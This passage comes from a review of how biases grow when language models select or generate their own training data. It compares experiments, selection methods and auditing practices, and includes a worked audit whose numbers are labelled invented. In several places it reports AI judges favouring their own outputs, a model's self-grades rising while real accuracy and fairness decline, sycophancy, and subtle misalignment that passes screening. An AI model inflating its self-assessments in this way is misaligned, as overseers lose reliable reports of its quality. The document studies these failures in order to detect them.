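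Biases grew reliably when the researchers combined carried-over weights with pairs that pushed the model away from its starting point. Carrying over the weights was not enough by itself. When the researchers trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without resetting it, they found no significant amplification. In the supervised hopelessness runs that they repeated with the same seed model, 16 of 30 showed amplification when weights were carried over, and 20 of 30 when they were not.

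*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the pairs mattered. It measured the shares of supportive, opposing and neutral responses that models gave on political topics during training. Supervised training on real user conversations raised the neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points in a small Llama model. DPO on a standard preference dataset then changed these shares by no more than 13 points on three topics. The chosen and rejected answers in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so training on them gives the model little signal about which stance to prefer. Preference training on pairs built to differ clearly in values did change the model's stances.

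The pairs that Roe and colleagues used differed in this way by design, because one answer came from a model with the trait and the other from a model without it. In the self-rewarding loop, the same model writes both answers, so any difference depends on how much its answers vary and on which ones the judge favours. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected answers grow more alike over the rounds, which weakens the training signal until it vanishes.

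The paper's remedy is to take rejected answers from the initial model. This keeps the training going, but Roe and colleagues built the pairs that made traits grow in the same way, so a developer who adopts it may remove a natural limit on bias. Taking the rejected answers from a more recent model may not help, since traits still grew when Roe and colleagues used the model from two rounds earlier.

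### Political lean in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that bias grew without a judge or preference pairs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then continued each article's title and each short block of its text. They joined the continuations into a new set of 1,518 articles, trained the next model on it, and repeated this for ten rounds. The paper does not clearly state whether each round continued from the previous round's weights.

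A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before any fine-tuning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced real articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of training on synthetic ones. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones.

Nobody selected the articles, but the model generated them deterministically instead of sampling. This may have added to the growth in bias, as beam search did in Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 experiment.

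The political labels also became harder to interpret as the text deteriorated. By the tenth round, the articles were largely incoherent. One repeated "the president" dozens of times, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right. Average perplexity fell as the text became repetitive, so a filter for low perplexity could have favoured the repetitive articles.

Reference data helped when it was balanced. In the tenth round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% when the researchers mixed 10% of the real articles into each round, and 42.7% when they kept all the earlier data, real and synthetic.

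The result was different in a second experiment that started with only centrist articles. The centrist share grew from 72.9% to 88.2% over successive rounds, even though each round included a tenth of the real articles. Those real articles were all centrist too, so the model was moving towards the mix in its reference data, as expected.

Wang and colleagues argue that bias growth and the decline in text quality have different causes, partly on the grounds that they involve different neurons. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that tracked bias and 1,033 had weights that tracked quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the overlap is poor evidence that the two processes are separate. The second experiment supports the argument better, because the real articles prevented the decline in quality but the centrist share still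 rose.

### What the first model already favours

In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues studied the problem in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* using iterated learning, a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. The theory treats each model as a learner that combines its training examples with a prior, meaning what it was inclined to believe beforehand. According to Roe and colleagues, Ren and colleagues proved that biases in the prior must grow under repeated training, and supported this with a DPO experiment on answer length. Some of their other experiments used in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

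Suppose each learner in a chain infers rule A or rule B from the previous learner's examples, and chooses A when the examples fit both. If 20% of the sets of examples are ambiguous, a chain that starts with B has an 89% chance of switching to A within ten rounds, compared with 40% if only 5% are ambiguous. It never switches back, because an ambiguous set always leads to A. More examples per round should make ambiguity rarer and slow the drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which tests the theory by fine-tuning on 50,000 passages per round, similarly predicts that a large dataset will slow the growth of bias without stopping it.

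This theory can also explain why traits faded in the supervised runs. Roe and colleagues added traits that the initial model rarely showed, then returned to that model in each round. Errors in copying the trait should therefore tend to move the next model back towards ordinary answers. But only about 5% of GPT-2's articles were left-leaning before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it, so its bias grew in a direction it already favoured. A developer would then worry mainly about the model's existing habits, and less about a trait that enters by accident through a few examples.

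The explanation doesn't fit every result. Some hopelessness runs reached trait scores above 80, although the initial models had scored below 5 and the explanation predicts a return to low scores. These runs used little data, so chance may have played a large part.

### Text from several models

The source of the training text can affect a model's self-preference, which matters if that model will choose the next round's data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on answers to the same general questions. The answers came from people, from one Llama model, or from several models of similar size. The experiment used one round of supervised training with no selection.

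The fine-tuned models then compared summaries of 100 news articles. The researchers measured self-preference as the judge's average preference for Llama's summaries minus its average for the others, so 0 means no preference. The ranges for the larger judge cover training answers from small, medium and large models.

| Source of the fine-tuning answers | Judge with 8 billion parameters | Judge with 70 billion parameters |
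|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Several models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Training on several models' answers reduced self-preference a little more than training on one model's. For the smaller judge, that one model was its own original version, so even a round of training on its own kind of text lowered its self-preference. This agrees with Roe and colleagues' finding that unfiltered self-training does not automatically strengthen a tendency.

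After training on human answers, the smaller judge picked every source's summaries almost exactly half the time, so it may have lost its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones along with its bias. The measure has no independent check on quality. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that the mixed data differed in style and other respects, so variety may not explain the whole difference between one source and several.

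### Why the results differ

The experiments used different selectors and measured different things, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | Selector | Rounds | Weights carried over? | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The model's own grades | 2 | Yes | Answers became 134% longer |
| Xu and colleagues, refinement | The model's own scores | 10 revisions | No training | GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 |
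| Roe and colleagues, answers | None | Up to 20 | Usually not | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | None | At least 4 | No | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
| Roe and colleagues, preference pairs | A rule favouring the newer model | At least 4 | Yes | Two of four traits grew strongly |
| Roe and colleagues, preference pairs with restarts | A rule favouring the newer model | At least 4 | No | Mostly no growth |
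| Wang and colleagues | None, but deterministic generation | 10 | Unclear | Right-leaning share rose from 53.7% to a peak of 67.6% |
| Schaffelder and Gatt, smaller judge, one source | None | 1 | Not applicable | Self-preference fell from 0.258 to 0.193 |

The best-supported explanation is that a bias grows only if every round shifts the model in the same direction. Preference pairs can cause such a shift, and carrying over the weights lets the shifts accumulate. Roe and colleagues tested this most directly by changing the starting weights while keeping the same rule for choosing pairs. Plain imitation doesn't cause a consistent shift unless something else does, such as deterministic generation or a tendency already present in the initial model. These could explain the GPT-2 result, but Wang and colleagues did not test them separately.

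The supervised results are therefore consistent with the selection formula. If every output goes into the next training set, no output has an advantage, so the formula predicts no change on average. That prediction doesn't apply when a developer keeps only the tenth of the outputs that the model rates highest, even if the training is supervised. Yuan and colleagues tried to improve a model this way and failed, which suggests that one round may have little effect on overall quality, but they did not report its effect on length or any other bias.

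None of these experiments measured a social bias while a model selected its own data over several rounds. Yuan and colleagues had a model select its data this way, but did not test for safety or fairness. Wang and colleagues tracked political lean, but did not use a selector. They cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who tracked gender and cultural bias over one to five rounds of training on synthetic data. Gaebler and colleagues showed that a biased selector can pass on gender stereotypes, but only over one round. A self-rewarding model could plausibly strengthen its own stereotypes as it lengthened its answers, but these experiments cannot show how fast that would happen, or whether the model would first run out of answers that differ enough to select between.

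## Setting up and auditing a selection loop

A developer who runs a selection loop therefore has to measure its effect on bias directly. Five decisions made before the first round can limit the risk, and a small trial can inform most of them.

### Five decisions

If a program can check some examples by running their code or comparing their final answers with known ones, the developer needs a model as a judge only for the rest of the pool. A judge from a different family than the model being fine-tuned avoids some self-preference, but the developer should still test it against human labels on a sample of the pool.

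The best auditor may differ from one bias to the next. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tests a second model that audits a judge's verdicts. Averaged over four kinds of bias, accuracy was 80.5% with no audit and 82.4% when GPT-4o did all the auditing. It reached 88.4% when the researchers picked a different auditor for each bias, partly by trying the candidates on 25 labelled examples per bias and dataset. Most of the improvement was on sycophancy, where accuracy was 63.0% with GPT-4o and 87.0% with the chosen auditor. The experiment assumed that the kind of bias was known in advance, but a developer often won't know it.

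The cut-off depends on how much of the pool is bad. To estimate this, the developer can sort the pool by score and have people label 50 examples from each tenth. If about 90% are good in every tenth except the lowest, there is no quality reason to discard more than that tenth. A developer who must discard more to save computation should check that the scorer's selection beats a random sample of the same size. Setting a separate cut-off for each group or task keeps each one's share of the data steady.

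The amount of reference data depends on how strongly the scorer favours one type of output and how far the developer will let that type spread. Rearranging the update formula for reference data gives the fraction needed:

α = (s′ − s) / (s′ − r)

Here s is the highest acceptable share of the favoured type, s′ is the share after one round of selection starting from s, and r is the share in the reference data. In the earlier example, the scorer favours headings by 1.2 to 1 and 60% of the reference examples have them. One round of selection would raise the share of outputs with headings from 70% to 73.7%, so holding it at 70% requires about 27% reference data. Holding it at 65% requires about 45% reference data. The developer can estimate the scorer's preference by comparing the share of headings before and after a trial selection.

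Restarting from the base model each round is the safer default for limiting bias, but the model may then lose skills that the newest data doesn't cover. A developer can check for this in the second round by training one copy from the base model and another from the first round's model, then comparing the results. Adding the earlier rounds' data to the training set may recover those skills, but it takes more computation.

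The developer should write down the stopping rule before the first round begins. A sensible rule is to continue only while an outside measure improves by more than it varies between repeated runs, and to stop if any bias measure passes a set limit. The developer then reverts to the last model that was within the limits. The model's grades for its own work should not affect when to stop or which model to keep.

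### Matching data to the model's mistakes

A developer can look for gaps directly by studying what the model gets wrong. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. Their model has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. They first fine-tuned it on about 2.9 million examples. When the gains levelled off, they trained it on another 512,000 examples, chosen as follows.

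1. Have the model answer mathematics and programming problems from a separate seed set with reference answers.
2. Have a judge compare each answer with the reference. For each wrong answer, the judge also writes down the error, the missing skills and the kind of training data that would help.
3. Have a larger model turn these notes into search queries, with weights that add up to 1.
4. For each query, retrieve the closest examples in the pool by comparing embeddings. Queries with more weight get more examples.
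5. Fill half of the mathematics and programming budgets this way and the other half at random. Choose all the examples in other subjects at random.

One seed problem was to find the regular polygons in which three random corners form an obtuse triangle with a given probability. The model counted triangles in a hexagon and never found a general formula. The judge recommended worked solutions that derive one, with separate cases for odd and even numbers of sides. One of the resulting mathematics queries, on polygons in coordinate geometry, had a weight of 0.017 and would retrieve 850 examples out of a mathematics budget of 100,000.

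The model averaged 74.4 over eleven tests, compared with 72.9 when the researchers chose all 512,000 examples at random. Both runs used the same starting model and pool, so this is a fair test of the selection method. The individual gains are harder to interpret. The score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by 3.6 points, but the test has 30 problems, so that is about one more problem solved. The score on the 2024 competition fell by 0.5. The largest gain, 4.8 points, was on following precise instructions, which was not one of the two targeted subjects. One of the programming queries was for problems with strict output formats, which may have helped.

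The reference answers give this method an external check that a self-rewarding model lacks. To use it, the developer needs those answers, a judge's analysis of every mistake and an embedding for every example in the pool. The method finds only weaknesses that the seed set tests. A seed set of mathematics problems won't show that a model gives women and men different career advice, but a set of paired questions that should get the same answer could.

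### Buying labels where the model is unsure

Reference answers may be too expensive to get for every question. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a fifth of the questions and relies on the model's majority vote for some of the others. The method uses reinforcement learning, so a developer would need to adapt it to build a fixed training set.

The model answers each question eight times. Two small networks then take the model's internal state, the spread of its answers and their lengths as input. The first estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right. The method keeps the 10% or 25% of questions with the highest estimates and, among these, gives less weight to those with lower estimates. For the remaining questions, the second network estimates how much the true answer would change the training signal. The researchers obtain true answers for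 the questions where this estimate is highest, up to 20% of each batch, and discard the other questions.

The change in the signal is the distance between two lists of rewards, one based on the vote and the other on the true answer. Each list is first rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table applies this to the earlier question, for which a model gave the answer 12 in five samples and 15 in three.

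| True answer | Effect of the label on the rewards | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None, because the vote was right | 0 |
| 15 | Every reward changes sign | 5.7 |
| Something else | Every reward becomes zero | 2.8 |

A label is therefore most useful when the right answer appears in only a minority of the attempts. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the distance is zero, because the rescaled rewards are all zero either way. The method can correct mistakes the model makes some of the time, but it would not request labels for questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

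The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| The method, with 20% true answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all questions | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

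The method closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between training on votes and training on full labels. Buying the same number of labels for randomly chosen questions was no better than buying none when the model also trained on votes for every other question. Those labels helped more when the researchers left the votes out. Both discarding doubtful votes and choosing which labels to buy therefore seem to matter.

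Training the 4-billion-parameter model took 22.2 hours, 8% longer than training on randomly chosen labels alone. Training with all the true answers took 28.7 hours because the model's answers grew longer. In the experiments with loops that rely on votes, vote accuracy fell steadily before the model's test scores collapsed, so a developer who checks the votes against a few hundred known answers might notice the problem early.

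### Limiting changes elsewhere

Data chosen to teach one skill can change other behaviour. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with *SAFE-DRIFT*, a selection method that needs a small target set for the skill and a reference set for the behaviour to preserve. The method uses the reference set to measure change, and the model does not train on it.

The method first calculates the direction in which each candidate would push the model's parameters. It then looks for the overall change that improves the target skill most without exceeding a budget ρ for changes on the reference set:

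maximise −g·Δ, subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ and a limit on the size of Δ

Δ is the change to the parameters, and g is the direction that would increase the loss on the target set fastest. The matrix F measures how sensitive the model's outputs on the reference set are to each parameter change. When both limits apply, the best Δ points along −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and a tighter budget makes α smaller. The method then picks examples whose combined effect on the parameters is close to this Δ.

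Suppose that two directions help the target skill equally, but the first has a side effect of 25 on the reference set and the second a side effect of 1. With α at 1, the method moves 13 times as far in the second direction as in the first (1/2 against 1/26). With α at 100, it moves only about 1.2 times as far. LESS, which ignores side effects, would move equally far in both.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 2 7B with four combinations of skill and protected behaviour. The table shows changes from the original model for three of these combinations, in points out of 100.

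| Skill taught | Measure | Random selection | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | HumanEval | +13.6 | +11.6 | +13.2 |
| | Stereotyped choices (StereoSet) | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Medicine | Medical exam questions | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| | TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| | Questions testing social bias (BBQ) | −2.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | +3.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
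| | MMLU | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In medicine, the method reduced truthfulness less than random selection did, but it improved medical skill less than half as much. The stereotype results look good, but they varied by about half a point or more between runs, so the difference from random selection could be chance. The budget also preserves whatever bias the model starts with. The original model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 64.9% of cases, and the method counts as successful if the fine-tuned model stays near that figure.

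A penalty during training may protect behaviour better than selection does. In a separate comparison on the medical task, SAFE-DRIFT gained 3.4 points on the exam questions and lost 3.5 on the protected tests. Prismatic Synthesis, which selects for variety, gained 3.0 points on the exam questions and 0.9 on the protected tests when the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities.

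They also tried replay, which mixes some of the reference set into the training data. On the programming task, LESS gained only 2.2 points with 10% replay and 2.4 with 20%. Going from 10% to 20% increased the change on the reference set for all three selection methods they tried, so more reference data is not automatically safer. The replayed examples were StereoSet sentences, and training on them may itself have shifted the model's predictions for such text.

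Selection took 83% of the total computation in the programming experiment and 99% in the medical one. Selection and training together took about 9 and 40 times as much computation, respectively, as training on a random subset. This extra computation gives the developer a budget that holds for a simplified calculation of one small update. The final model may still exceed the budget, and the budget may not protect behaviour that the reference set leaves out.

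Across five models, SAFE-DRIFT reduced the change on the reference set by 31–60% compared with training on the full pool. Most of that reduction seems to come from using only 15% of the data, because random subsets of the same size reduced the change by 20–66%.

### What to measure

Data can pass example-by-example screening and still shift a model's behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this with data that Claude wrote for a small research model. Screening can be improved by judging whether each example would contribute to misalignment if a model trained on many like it, as in the prompt from *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), but auditors also have to test the trained model.

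Five measures cover most of what can go wrong in a selection loop:

- the share of each group or task that the filter keeps
- the judge's agreement with human labels
- accuracy on hard questions with known answers
- the variety of the model's answers
- a measure of bias on a fixed outside test

The human labels should cover both selected and rejected examples from the current round, because a judge's accuracy on old answers may not carry over to new ones. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) describes a check on 198 answers, drawn at random within each subject and personal attribute to cover them all. Three people rated each answer. The judge's correlation with their average was 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Individual raters agreed with one another even less, so one person's opinion is a poor standard for qualities like helpfulness.

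*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a human check of 600 GPT-4o verdicts that found 90.9% agreement. Most of the disagreements were about completeness, specificity and clarity, so a model can have high overall agreement with humans and still judge style poorly.

Developers can also plant errors to see whether the filter catches them. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tests the model behind a data filter on texts with deliberately wrong labels. An independent model given the same test agreed with people at least as well as the filter's model did. This suggests that the filter was not just approving text from its own model family.

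### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. In each round, a model answers 40,000 new questions: 28,000 general questions in standard English, 4,000 general questions in other varieties of English, and 8,000 multi-step calculations. The newest model grades the answers, and the developer keeps the 10,000 with the highest grades. Human-written examples make up a fifth of the training set, and each round of training starts from the previous round's weights.

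To measure variety, people count the different approaches among ten answers to the same open question. The bias measure uses 2,000 requests for career advice, each given to the model once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The gap is the difference between the two versions in how often the model recommends the better-paid of two jobs.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
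|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average grade for its own answers, out of 10 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Kept: standard English | – | 26% | 28% | 30% |
| Kept: other varieties of English | – | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Kept: calculations | – | 23% | 19% | 16% |
| Judge's agreement with 200 human labels | 80% | 79% | 74% | 66% |
| Accuracy on 500 hard questions | 40% | 46% | 45% | 37% |
| Different approaches in ten answers | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
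| Gap between men and women, percentage points | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The model's own grades rise in every round, so a developer who looked only at them would keep going. The outside measures show that the developer should stop. Accuracy improves at first and then falls below its starting level, answers become more alike, and the gap between men and women more than triples. The filter also keeps fewer and fewer answers to questions in other varieties of English, and people agree less with the judge's choices.

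Training on the model's own answers might have caused the same damage without a filter, so the developer runs two controls from the same starting model. The random-selection control keeps 10,000 of its 40,000 answers at random, and the unfiltered control keeps them all. Human-written examples still make up a fifth of each training set, and each control's own model writes the answers for its next round.

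| Measure (invented numbers) | Start | Selected | Random | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after round 1 | 40% | 46% | 45% | 46% |
| Accuracy after round 3 | 40% | 37% | 46% | 47% |
| Different approaches after round 3 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Gap between men and women after round 3 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 6 |

The random control gets the same amount of training as the main run, so the difference between them is the effect of selection. The difference between the starting model and the random control is the effect of training. After three rounds, training had raised accuracy by 6 points and selection had lowered it by 9, so accuracy in the main run fell by 3 points. Comparing the main run only with the starting model would have shown just this 3-point fall and greatly understated the harm from selection.

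Selection accounts for 7 of the 9 points added to the gap between men and women. The other 2 points also appear in the random control, but they are within the test's margin of error, which is up to about 3 points for each figure. The random and unfiltered controls differ only in the amount of data, and their results are nearly the same, so keeping only a quarter of the answers did little harm by itself. If the unfiltered control had done far better than the random one, the developer should have kept more data.

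In the first round, accuracy rose by 6 points, but it also rose by 5 in the control with random selection. That 1-point difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 6 points for 500 questions. The 9-point difference after round 3 is only moderately larger than the margin of error. The developer should repeat each run with new random choices, because Roe and colleagues found that the same settings could amplify a trait in one run and not in another.

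With a 7-point limit on the gap between men and women, the loop would have stopped after round 2 and gone back to the model from round 1. That model is no more accurate than the one from the random control, so the scorer has not yet proved worth using. Before trying again, the developer could break down the human labels by group to see whether the judge rejects good answers to questions in other varieties of English. Another run with the original model as a fixed judge would show whether updating the judge made things worse.

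If the developer uses a test to decide when to stop the loop, that test becomes part of the selection, so the final model needs a separate test. Liu and colleagues kept their evaluation problems apart from the seed problems and removed from the pool anything that overlapped with either set.

In this example, the random control trains on 12,500 examples per round, the same as the main run, and needs no scoring. The unfiltered control trains on 50,000, which is two-thirds of all the training in the audit. A developer with limited compute could run the unfiltered control in the first round only and the random control in every round.
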